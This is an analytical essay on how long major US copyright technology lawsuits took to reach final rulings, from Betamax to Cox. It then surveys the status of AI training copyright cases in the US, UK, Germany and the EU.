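| Viacom v. YouTube (video hosting) | Mar 2007 | Jun 2010 | Apr 2012 | None: settled Mar 2014 | 5.1 | More than 7.0 |
| Google v. Oracle (software code) | Aug 2010 | May 2012 | May 2014 | Apr 2021 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
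| ABC v. Aereo (television online) | Mar 2012 | Jul 2012 | Apr 2013 | Jun 2014 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Sony Music v. Cox (internet access) | Jul 2018 | Dec 2019 | Feb 2024 | Mar 2026 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

The nine cases that reached a final decision took a median of 4.3 years and ranged from 1.2 to 10.6. The median is sensitive to the choice of cases because none took between 4.3 and 7.2 years. Adding one more case could raise it to as much as 5.7 years but lower it only to 4.0.

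Appeals court rulings came sooner, and they set binding precedent within their circuit. Across all ten cases, the median time to the first appeals ruling was 3.3 years. That median includes the 2014 ruling in Google v. Oracle, which decided only whether copyright covered the code. The appeals court did not rule on fair use until March 2018, 7.6 years after Oracle sued.

### Napster and the early appeal

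Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers and ran a central index of the available files. Record companies sued in December 1999 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel granted it in July 2000. Federal law lets parties appeal immediately when a judge grants or refuses an injunction. The Ninth Circuit suspended Patel's order within days, heard the appeal in October and ruled in February 2001 that the record companies would probably win. Napster shut its service that summer, and the case never reached trial.

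The three quickest cases in the table all went to an appeals court this way. Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs, won an injunction against Google over the thumbnails in its image search, and the Ninth Circuit reversed on that point. Aereo streamed broadcast television to subscribers from thousands of tiny antennas, one for each viewer. The television networks lost their request for an injunction in the trial court and on appeal, but the Supreme Court took the case and ruled for them 27 months after they sued. The median is 2.3 years for these three cases and 7.4 years for the other six with a final word.

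Part of that gap may come from the cases themselves. Plaintiffs tend to ask for an early injunction when the facts are simple and the harm looks urgent, and such cases might have moved quickly anyway. The early appeal also produces a provisional answer, because the judges consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win, based on evidence the parties gathered in a few months.

### Video recorders and a second argument

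Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax recorder in November 1976, seeking damages and an order against making and selling the machine. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case* suggests Universal may also have sued because its parent company was about to test its own home video system, a laserdisc player called DiscoVision, in autumn 1977.

The trial began on 30 January 1979, more than two years after the complaint. In the meantime, each side surveyed several hundred Betamax owners about what they recorded and whether they kept the tapes. The trial judge ruled for Sony, but in 1981 the Ninth Circuit reversed and told the judge to devise a remedy for the studios. According to the US Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the justices heard argument on 18 January 1983, had not finished studying the case when their term ended, and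 ordered a second argument for October. They ruled 5–4 for Sony on 17 January 1984, almost a year after the first argument.

The trial court took nearly three years, and the two higher courts took a little over two years each. Reargument added only about six months, since the Supreme Court would otherwise have ruled by the summer of 1983. Most of the seven years was the ordinary time three courts needed to decide the case, and there was no early injunction to shorten it.

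### File sharing and the Supreme Court's queue

The film studios and record companies sued Grokster and similar services eight months after their victory over Napster. MGM's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief for Copyright Infringement*, dated 2 October 2001, noted that the press had called the defendants the "next Napster". These services had no central index of files, so the Napster ruling did not clearly cover them. The trial court and the Ninth Circuit both ruled in their favour.

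The Supreme Court then moved quickly. The studios filed their petition on 8 October 2004 and the Court accepted it on 10 December, according to *MGM v. Grokster*, a collection of case documents from EFF, the digital rights group that defended one of the services. The Court ruled on 27 June 2005, less than nine months after the petition.

The same stage took 19 months in the suit against Cox, a company that sells internet access. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* lists each step. Cox filed its petition in August 2024 after a two-month extension, and the record companies got an extra month to reply. In November the Court asked the federal government for its opinion, and the government gave it in late May 2025. The justices accepted the case on 30 June, too late for that term, heard it in December and ruled on 25 March 2026. The request to the government alone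 added six months, which no one could have predicted from the trial court's calendar.

A jury found against Cox in December 2019, and the Fourth Circuit did not rule until February 2024. Motions over the verdict kept the case in the trial court for about the first year of that period. The appeal then lasted about three years, roughly twice the 17 months from complaint to verdict.

A Supreme Court ruling did not end the Grokster lawsuit either. In 2005 the Court overturned the rulings in the services' favor but left the trial judge to decide liability and any injunction. *Music Industry Announces Grokster Settlement* (2005) reports that Grokster's owners settled that November, and other defendants later settled or moved to do so. One service, StreamCast, kept fighting until the US District Court for the Central District of California held it liable in September 2006, in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer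 Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2006). The judge issued an injunction in October 2007, six years after the complaint.

### Google Books and the rejected settlement

Google began scanning the collections of major research libraries in 2004 so people could search inside the books. The Authors Guild, which represents published writers, sued in September 2005 on behalf of all authors in the same position, and five large publishers sued a month later. The parties spent most of the next six years trying to settle.

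*The Copyright Battle Continues* (Publishers Weekly, 2016) gives a timeline of the Google Books case. In October 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell access to whole books and pay the copyright owners. They amended it in November 2009 after the Justice Department and foreign copyright owners objected. In March 2011 Judge Denny Chin refused to approve the deal because he considered it unfair to the authors in the class. By then the suit was five and a half years old, and no court had considered whether the scanning was fair use.

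An early appeal over whether the authors could sue as a group then delayed the main question further. Chin certified them as a class in May 2012, and Google appealed at once. The Second Circuit halted the case during the appeal, and in July 2013 it set the class order aside and told Chin to decide fair use first. He ruled for Google on that question four months later. The Second Circuit agreed in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined the case the following April. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Authors Guild v. Google Case* (2016) notes that only seven justices took part, with four votes still needed to accept the case. In the Napster case, by contrast, an appeal over an injunction had brought the main question forward by years.

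In September 2011, while the Google case was still pending, the Guild sued HathiTrust, a digital library that Google's partner universities had built from the same scans. That case involved no settlement negotiations. A trial judge ruled that the copying was fair use in October 2012, and the Second Circuit upheld the main findings in June 2014, 2.7 years after the complaint and 16 months before the same court ruled in the Google case.

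### Two trials over the same code

Oracle sued Google in 2010 for copying parts of the Java programming language into its Android phone software. A jury in 2012 could not agree on whether the copying was fair use, and the judge then ruled that copyright did not protect the code. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in 2014, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and a second jury found fair use in 2016. The Federal Circuit reversed again in 2018. The Supreme Court then took the case, postponed the argument because of the pandemic, and ruled for Google in April 2021.

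The appeals in Oracle's suit went to the Federal Circuit, which specialises in patents, because Oracle had also claimed patent infringement. That court has to apply the regional circuit's copyright law, but its reading of that law does not bind the regional courts. Its two rulings therefore gave no binding answer for other copyright cases in California.

### Counting the cases that settled

The median of 4.3 years leaves out Viacom v. YouTube because the case settled before a final ruling. The media company Viacom sued for $1 billion in 2007, lost, won a partial reversal from the Second Circuit in 2012, lost again, and settled in March 2014 while its second appeal was pending. The case is censored, meaning that a final ruling would have taken more than seven years but no one knows how much more. Leaving out such cases makes courts look faster than they are, because longer disputes have more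 time to settle and so are more likely to be excluded.

Two of the Google Books suits also belong in this group. The publishers settled in October 2012, seven years after suing. The Library Copyright Alliance's *Google Books Litigation Tree* (2015) shows that photographers, who sued Google separately in 2010, settled in 2014. These two suits bring the sample to twelve cases, nine with a final ruling and three without.

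Statisticians handle such data with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts a censored case for as long as it was open and then removes it from the pool:

- By 4.3 years, five of the twelve cases had their final word. The share still without one is 7 ÷ 12, or 58%.
- The photographers' case leaves the pool after about 4.4 years, and the publishers' and Viacom's cases leave after about 7.0. The share stays at 58%, because none of the three produced an answer.
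- Four cases remain. One of them, Sony, got its answer at 7.2 years, so the share falls to 58% × 3 ÷ 4, or 44%.

The median is 7.2 years, when the share of disputes without a court answer first drops below half. Three cases that the parties settled raised the median by almost three years. Counting each settlement as an answer would have given 5.7 years, which is the wrong figure for a forecaster who wants to know when the law will become clear.

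The method assumes that the settled cases would otherwise have lasted about as long as the others still open at that point, which is doubtful here. Viacom and YouTube were close to a second appeals ruling when they settled, so their case might have finished within a year or two. Priest and Klein's argument also implies that settled disputes differ from those that parties fight to the end. With twelve cases, the 7.2-year estimate could plausibly be several years too high or too low, so it is best taken as a sign that 4.3 is too low.

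### Why famous cases mislead

People remember these lawsuits because most of them produced an important ruling, so the list was partly chosen by outcome. A forecaster looking at a new complaint doesn't know whether it will produce one. Most copyright suits end within a few years without answering a general question, and some defendants run out of money first. For example, television companies sued SonicBlue in 2001 over ReplayTV, a digital video recorder that could skip advertisements. SonicBlue went bankrupt in 2003, before a court had ruled on whether the recorder was legal.

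The choice of cases can bias the median in either direction. A list that omits abandoned disputes makes final answers look more certain and quicker than they are. A list of celebrated cases also includes too many from the Supreme Court, which take longer because they go through an extra stage. The five Supreme Court decisions in the table took a median of 7.2 years. The less famous HathiTrust suit took 2.7 years, and adding it to the nine finished cases lowers their median from 4.3 to 4.0 years.

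A lawsuit's length is also a poor measure of how long a legal question stays open. The first book-scanning suit began in September 2005, and the first appeals ruling came 8.7 years later in a different case. For file sharing, the Supreme Court's answer came 5.6 years after the first suit against Napster, although neither that suit nor the one the Court decided took that long to reach its final ruling. A better measure runs from the first lawsuit that raises a question to the first binding answer in any lawsuit that raises it.

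### How much each ruling settled

Even a final word usually covered one use of a technology and left its neighbours for later.

| Ruling | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Sony (Supreme Court, 1984) | Taping free broadcasts at home to watch later is fair use, and selling the recorder is lawful | Building a library of tapes; taping pay channels |
| Napster (Ninth Circuit, 2001) | Trading whole songs is not fair use, and an operator that knows of particular infringing files can be liable | Networks without a central index |
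| Kelly and Perfect 10 (Ninth Circuit, 2003 and 2007) | Thumbnails in image search are fair use | Storing and showing full-size copies |
| Grokster (Supreme Court, 2005) | A company that promotes infringement is liable for it | How much lawful use protects a company that does not promote it |
| Aereo (Supreme Court, 2014) | Relaying live broadcasts to paying subscribers needs permission | Cloud storage and other online services |
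| Authors Guild (Second Circuit, 2015) | Scanning books for search and short extracts is fair use | Showing longer passages; other uses of the scans |
| Oracle (Supreme Court, 2021) | Google's copying of the Java code was fair use | Whether copyright covers such code at all |
| Cox (Supreme Court, 2026) | Continuing to serve customers who infringe is not enough for contributory liability | When a service counts as tailored to infringement |

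The Sony ruling depended heavily on evidence about how people used video recorders in the late 1970s. Most users recorded a programme, watched it once and erased it. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far. Together they owned well under 10% of television programming, and many other copyright holders did not mind home taping. Different evidence could have led to a different ruling, and four justices would have ruled the other way even on this evidence.

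The book-scanning ruling is just as closely tied to its details. A search displayed at most three extracts from a book, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently hid one extract on every page and one page in every ten. It displayed no extracts from dictionaries, cookbooks or short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader needed. The judges approved this system "at least under present conditions". The precedent binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but judges elsewhere had already approved similar copying. The opinion cites the two image search cases and a 2009 Fourth Circuit ruling on software that stores students' essays to detect plagiarism. Courts settled this question through a series of rulings over more than a decade, without a Supreme Court decision, although the Authors Guild petitioned the Court to hear its case.

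*Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005) is the clearest example of a court leaving a question for later. The studios asked the US Supreme Court to say how much lawful use a product needs before the Sony ruling protects its maker. The Court found that the services had deliberately encouraged infringement and decided the case on that ground, leaving the Sony question "for a day when that may be required". EFF, which had represented the losing side, complained that the Court had "punted on the hard questions".

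That day came almost 21 years later, with Cox. Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* that the jury had awarded $1 billion for infringement of more than 10,000 works. The Fourth Circuit threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement by serving customers it knew were copying music. The Supreme Court reversed, ruling that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning.

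Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the Sony, Grokster and Cox decisions as a trio "each issued a generation apart". It also says that Cox overturned decades of lower-court rulings that had based liability on knowledge. Napster was one of the best known of these rulings, and lawyers had treated its rule as settled for 25 years when the Supreme Court adopted a narrower one. A quick answer from an appeals court can therefore be binding for decades and still be replaced.

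Some cases reach the Supreme Court without producing a national answer. Justice Blackmun noted in his Sony dissent that the Court had taken up fair use twice before, in 1958 and 1975, and split evenly both times. A tie leaves the lower court's judgment in place and sets no precedent. Ties are possible whenever a justice withdraws, as Justice Kagan did from the Google Books petition.

### When Congress answered instead

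In the 1960s cable television companies picked up broadcast signals with tall antennas and sold the service to homes with poor reception. Copyright owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for the cable companies in 1968 and again in 1974. Congress reversed both results in the Copyright Act of 1976, eight years after the first ruling, as part of a general revision of copyright law that had been under way since the 1950s. Under the Act, cable companies need a licence, but they get it automatically by paying fees under rules set by the Act, so they don't have to negotiate with each copyright owner.

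In 2014 the Court applied the statute to Aereo's newer technology. A majority of the justices concluded that Aereo was doing much the same as the cable companies Congress had wanted to cover, and Aereo lost largely for that reason. Congress had never considered a service like Aereo's, so the Court still had to decide whether it was similar enough to those companies.

Courts and Congress settled the dispute over player pianos much faster. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls that operated them were not copies of the music. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers control over such recordings, but again limited it with a compulsory licence, at two cents a roll. In both disputes, copyright owners lost in court, and Congress then gave them a right to payment but no power to refuse use.

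Congress has also corrected the courts on fair use. In 1987 the Second Circuit wrote that unpublished works are normally protected from fair use copying, which alarmed biographers and historians. Five years later, in 1992, Congress amended the statute so that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use. The amendment dealt only with this narrow point and left the four fair use factors unchanged.

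These examples may make legislation look more likely than it is, because disputes that produced no statute are easier to overlook. The majority in Sony suggested that Congress might "take a fresh look" at home taping. Congress held hearings and considered royalties on recorders and blank tapes, but it passed no such law for video. Nor has it overturned any of the rulings in the table. A forecaster who expects Congress to act after a court decision needs a reason specific to the dispute, such as a recent loss by an organised industry.

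### How closely these cases resemble the AI ones

Five of the ten lawsuits (Sony, Napster, Grokster, YouTube and Cox) were about a company's responsibility for copying by its customers. They resemble an output case in which a user asks a chatbot for a copyrighted text. In a training case the developer makes the copies itself, as Google did when it scanned books. The closest precedents for a training case are therefore the two image search cases, along with Authors Guild and, because of its fair use dispute, Oracle. These four cases took 3.0, 4.3, 10.6 and 10.6 years, almost the whole range of the sample. Their median is 7.4 years, but adding HathiTrust lowers it to 4.3, so the group is too small to narrow the estimate.

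The largest difference between AI and these earlier disputes is the number of lawsuits. Courts considered video recorders and online television mainly through one case each, so a delay in that case delayed the answer. Dozens of AI suits are moving at once, and the first appeals ruling can come from any of them. If three independent suits each had a 50% chance of producing an appeals ruling within a given period, the chance of at least one ruling would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real suits are less independent, since judges wait for each other's rulings and may combine cases, and a settlement in one suit can encourage settlements in others. Still, the first answer should take less time than the median for a single lawsuit. The time to a national answer might not shorten as much, because the Supreme Court usually waits for appeals courts to disagree.

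The AI class actions resemble the Google Books dispute, in which the judge rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell books in the future unless their owners objected. He thought this was unfair to authors who were not taking part in the case. Anthropic's settlement, the most important in the AI cases so far, paid for past copying, and a court approved it in less than a year. A company that tried to buy permission for future training from a whole class of authors might face more of the problems that Google did.

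Some defendants kept operating while they waited for a ruling. Publishers Weekly reports that Google kept scanning almost without interruption through ten years of litigation and passed 20 million books. The programme was already winding down when the Supreme Court declined the case. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who followed the suit from the start, thought the outcome had become "pretty insignificant" for both authors and Google. Napster, under an injunction, closed within two years of the complaint. Whether a plaintiff seeks and gets an early injunction affects how soon an appeals court rules and whether the defendant's business survives until then.

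## How far have the cases about AI training got?

More than 100 suits had been filed against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits that month. The first appeals ruling came in the oldest training case, whose defendant had closed more than five years earlier.

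### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence built a search engine to answer lawyers' plainly worded questions with passages from judicial opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, and Ross had about ten million, but it also needed examples of good answers to train its program. It hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters's editors attach to each opinion. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its program on the memos, but users never saw a headnote in its answers.

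Thomson Reuters sued Ross in Delaware in May 2020. Ross shut down early the next year but kept defending the case. A closed company has no product to protect and little money to offer, which may help explain why the two sides never settled.

Judge Stephanos Bibas, who normally sits on the Third Circuit, heard the case as a visiting trial judge. In September 2023 he left fair use largely to a jury. Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS* explains that the answer depended on what the program did with the headnotes. Bibas wrote that the copying was transformative if the program only analyzed their language patterns to learn how to produce quotations from opinions. The law firm thought this helped Ross, even if the search engine sometimes repeated a headnote by accident.

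In August 2024, days before the jury trial, Bibas postponed it and invited both sides to argue for summary judgment again. On 11 February 2025, before any jury had heard the case, he ruled against Ross. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* describes the ruling as the first US decision on fair use in AI training. A forecaster who had relied on the 2023 opinion would have been misled, because the same judge reached the opposite result 17 months later on largely the same evidence.

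Bibas first had to decide what Ross had copied. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and found that no reasonable juror could deny that Ross had copied 2,243 of them. ABA Journal puts the total number of headnotes in dispute at 21,787, so he decided the question for about a tenth of them and left the others for trial.

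On fair use, the judge found that two factors favoured each side. The headnotes were not very creative and Ross's answers did not reproduce them, which favoured Ross on the second and third factors. But he now found that the use was not transformative, because Ross had copied material from one legal research tool to build another. In 2023 he had relied on older cases in which programmers copied software to reach the unprotected ideas inside it. He now thought those cases did not help Ross, because it could have read the opinions without copying the headnotes.

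On the fourth factor, Bibas counted harm to the markets for legal research and for AI training data. Thomson Reuters did not have to show that it had sold such data or used it itself. Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes him as saying that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

The Third Circuit heard the appeal on 11 June 2026. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability, in Ross* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* says the judges repeatedly asked who wins if each side takes two fair use factors. Ross's lawyer said that Ross still would, but Sterne Kessler thought the judges sounded doubtful. When the lawyer attributed the copying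 to the time pressure on a start-up, a judge said this "sounds very commercial". The judges' questions pointed to the eventual result, as they had in the tariff case.

The panel affirmed on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes had the "creative spark" copyright requires and that Ross had used them for a purpose highly similar to Thomson Reuters's. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses* that the judges considered the use only minimally transformative, because the training data directly powered a rival commercial product. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

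The ruling's effect on other AI companies depends on which kind of market harm later courts emphasize. If they focus on the loss of Westlaw customers, the precedent mainly threatens developers who train on a company's material in order to compete with it. If they follow Mills's broader reading, which rests on lost licensing, it threatens nearly every developer, since publishers already sell licences for news and books.

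Developers will respond to the precedent mainly by pointing to the judge's statement that Ross's tool was not generative. A chatbot writes new text for many purposes, so a court could find its training more transformative than Ross's. Copyright owners can reply that Ross lost even though its answers contained none of the copied text, while some chatbots reproduce text they were trained on. Both arguments are consistent with the opinion.

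The appeal also settled slightly less than Bibas had asked. One of his certified questions covered both the headnotes and the Key Number System, Westlaw's index of legal topics. Ross never argued the point about the index, so the panel did not address it.

Ross then had two weeks to ask for a rehearing, which the court's clerk extended to 3 November, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). Ross complained in its petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", Law360 reported. Faisal reports that the court refused a rehearing on 2 December and that Ross's lawyers plan to petition the Supreme Court, with the petition ordinarily due by early March. Meanwhile, the Third Circuit's ruling remains binding in its territory.

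### Two rulings in one week

In June 2025, two judges of the federal court for northern California ruled on chatbots trained on pirated books. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June, and Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Both ruled for the developer on training, which they considered highly transformative.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup treated the training, the scanning and the pirate collection as separate uses. He found that the training was fair use. He found that the scanning was too, because it only replaced paper copies Anthropic owned with digital ones. But Anthropic had kept the pirated books as a permanent library, including some it had decided not to train on. He held that building this collection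 was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with the books. That ruling led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

Meta discussed licences with publishers before it turned to pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria judged the downloads by their purpose, which was training, and did not treat them as a separate use. A pirate source might still count against a developer, for example if the downloads helped the pirate sites survive, but the 13 authors had no evidence of this.

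Under Alsup's approach, a developer can win on training and still owe damages for every pirated book it kept, while under Chhabria's, winning on training largely defeats the claims over the downloads too.

The judges disagreed just as sharply about market dilution. The authors suing Anthropic argued that its models would produce a mass of competing books. Alsup compared this argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing works, and said copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because a child who learns to write cannot produce countless books in a fraction of the time a human author needs.

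Chhabria thought dilution could be the strongest argument a copyright owner has, and that developers would lose many cases because of it. Its force would vary with the kind of work. Machine-written romance or spy novels could take sales from ordinary human ones, while readers of a famous novelist would be less likely to accept a substitute. Meta won because the authors had barely raised the theory and had offered no evidence for it. They had argued instead that Llama might reproduce their books, but their own expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. They had also claimed the loss of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every unlicensed use costs the owner the fee for that use, so counting the fees would make the fourth factor always favour the owner. Alsup also refused to count them.

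The Ross ruling is hardest to reconcile with the California ones on this point.

| Ruling | Was training transformative? | Do lost training licences count? | Does dilution count? | Pirated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, trial court, Feb 2025 | No | Yes | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| Ross, Third Circuit, Sept 2026 | Only minimally | Yes, on Mills's reading | Not at issue | Not at issue |
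| Bartz, trial court, June 2025 | Highly | No | No | A separate infringement |
| Kadrey, trial court, June 2025 | Highly | No | Yes, with evidence | Judged by the purpose of training |

The two California rulings come from trial courts, so the table does not show a circuit split. A split would require the Ninth Circuit to side with them. The settlement in *Bartz* prevented that case from taking the training question there. An ordinary appeal in *Kadrey* had to wait until Chhabria had dealt with one remaining claim, that Meta had distributed books as well as copying them. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing method that can upload pieces of a file to strangers while downloading the rest. The fair use ruling did not cover such uploads.

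Evidence in *Kadrey* about how Meta obtained its data apparently led two producers of adult films to sue the company in July 2025, according to *Generative AI*, a case tracker from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They allege that Meta used BitTorrent to copy and distribute at least 2,396 of their films.

### The consolidated case in New York

The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling the suits by the New York Times, other news publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Times sued only after months of failed negotiations. OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the complaint in February 2024, and Stein took 13 months to rule. He let the main copyright claims proceed and dismissed a state-law claim that the defendants had misappropriated the newspaper's work. In August 2024 the Times added about seven million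 works to its suit. In April 2025 the panel that coordinates related federal cases sent Stein the suits that authors had filed in California.

Microsoft argued in its September 2026 motion for summary judgment that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The publishers responded that Microsoft and OpenAI want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Judge Stein had not ruled by early December.

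Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. Damages for all of them at the statutory minimum of $750 each would total $8.1 billion. The total could be much lower, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, and the two sides could dispute whether a newspaper's articles are separate works.

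Outsiders have filed an unusual number of briefs. Stein approved 56 on 6 November, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Supporters of the publishers and authors include trade groups for book publishers and record companies, the screenwriters' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI and Microsoft have the support of technology trade groups, EFF, the American Library Association and Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely. Harfield (2026), in *Majority of 'In Re: OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation' Amicus Briefs*, counted 52 briefs a few days earlier and found that most supported the copyright owners, but Harfield writes for the Copyright Alliance, which filed one of those briefs.

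OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings on 30 October and left out every brief for the other side. It included an excerpt from the law professor Matthew Sag's brief, which Hendrix lists as supporting neither party. The Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers and film-makers, also said it favoured no outcome, but its argument that training licences are workable helps the publishers. The labels on these briefs therefore don't reliably show what they argue.

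The number of briefs is a poor guide to how a judge will rule. The federal government's filing is the most likely to influence the ruling. The Justice Department told Judge Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Stein does not have to follow the department, and the government has not been consistent. In May 2025, the Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory, which several of the briefs for OpenAI attack.

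Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the government's position while its appeal was pending, and that Thomson Reuters replied that the position did not support Ross's defence. The panel still ruled against Ross. The ruling is only weak evidence about the New York case, because the government was writing about generative tools and the panel stressed that Ross's tool was not generative.

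The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind Stein, who must follow the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit's Google Books decision favours OpenAI because it approved copying whole books for a new purpose. But its 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, favours the publishers. In that case, the court counted lost licence fees against Texaco where a market for licences already existed or was likely to develop. OpenAI has bought licences from several news companies, so the publishers can argue that such a market exists. This makes the licensing argument stronger in New York than in San Francisco. The plaintiffs should also be better prepared to argue dilution, since they have had more than a year to study what Chhabria found missing.

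Stein can also rule for neither side. Like Bibas in 2023, he could decide that a jury must settle disputed facts, perhaps about how far chatbots replace newspapers. Or he could rule separately on training and on what the chatbot does afterwards. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, urges that approach. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

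### Other American suits

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of at least 500 songs. Judge Eumi Lee refused them an early injunction in March 2025. They had argued that unlicensed training was destroying a market for lyrics as training data. She said they were asking her to define that market before any court had decided whether developers needed a licence. After *Bartz* revealed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies, the publishers tried to add claims about them. Lee refused in October 2025 because the publishers should have investigated earlier, so they filed a second suit over those copies in January 2026.

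Lee is also the judge in *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, in which writers and illustrators are suing over Google's models and want to represent everyone in their position. Lee has to find time for both suits, so their chances of a ruling are not independent. Class certification may also delay the Google suit, as it did the Google Books case.

The visual artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, began in January 2023. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of it that October but let the artists rewrite their complaint. In August 2024 he allowed their main copyright claims to go ahead against four companies, including Stability AI and Midjourney, which make image generators. The artists argue that an image model contains compressed copies of the pictures it was trained on. If so, distributing the model would itself be copying, even when no output resembles an artist's work.

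### London, Munich and Luxembourg

European courts have already ruled on whether a model contains copies. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, claiming it had trained its Stable Diffusion image generator on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It was left with the argument that the model was itself an infringing copy, which British law forbids importing.

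Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's import claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that the law could apply to intangible things such as software, but held that a model that has never stored a copy of a photograph cannot be an infringing copy of it. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over early versions of the model that generated its watermarks. She gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question. Her ruling does not decide whether training in Britain would be lawful, although news reports often described it as a victory for AI training.

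A week later, a regional court in Munich reached a very different conclusion in a case against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT would recite almost word for word after a simple request. The court reasoned that the model must contain the lyrics in some form, and that fixing them in its parameters was reproduction under copyright law. It held that the European exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers the copying needed to analyse a work but not the storage of the work in a finished model. It also held that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible for the recited lyrics. OpenAI could appeal.

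The London and Munich decisions conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the London judge found, on the evidence, that the model did not hold Getty's photographs, while the Munich judges had seen a model reproduce the lyrics. Evidence of memorisation could matter as much in *Andersen*, where the artists also say that the model holds copies of their work.

The case with the widest reach in Europe is the press publisher Like Company's suit against Google over a chatbot answer that drew on one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian trial court referred the dispute to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. It asked whether training a chatbot is reproduction, whether the text and data mining exception covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when an answer repeats a publisher's text. The Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law binds courts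 in all 27 member states, including those in Munich. American procedure does not normally let a trial court put such questions directly to the highest court.

### How far the schedules slipped

The clearest delay is in the Ross case, where the jury trial was due in August 2024 but had still not happened 27 months later, because Bibas changed his mind and then sent the main question to the appeals court. Extra time for Ross's rehearing petition added three weeks. In *Andersen*, Orrick postponed the trial from September 2026 to April 2027.

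*Bartz* mostly kept to its schedule. Alsup ruled on fair use ten months after the authors sued, certified a class within a month of that ruling and held to a trial date of 1 December 2025. Anthropic settled more than three months before the trial date. A firm schedule can therefore lead to a quick trial-court ruling but prevent a binding one on appeal, by pushing the defendant to settle first.

The time to the first ruling on the merits also varies widely. For the ten earlier technology cases, the median was about 17 months.

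| Case | Filed | First merits ruling | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | May 2020 | Feb 2025 | 57 |
| Getty v. Stability AI (UK) | Jan 2023 | Nov 2025 | 34 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Jul 2023 | Jun 2025 | 24 |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Dec 2023 | None by early Dec 2026 | More than 35 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | 10 |
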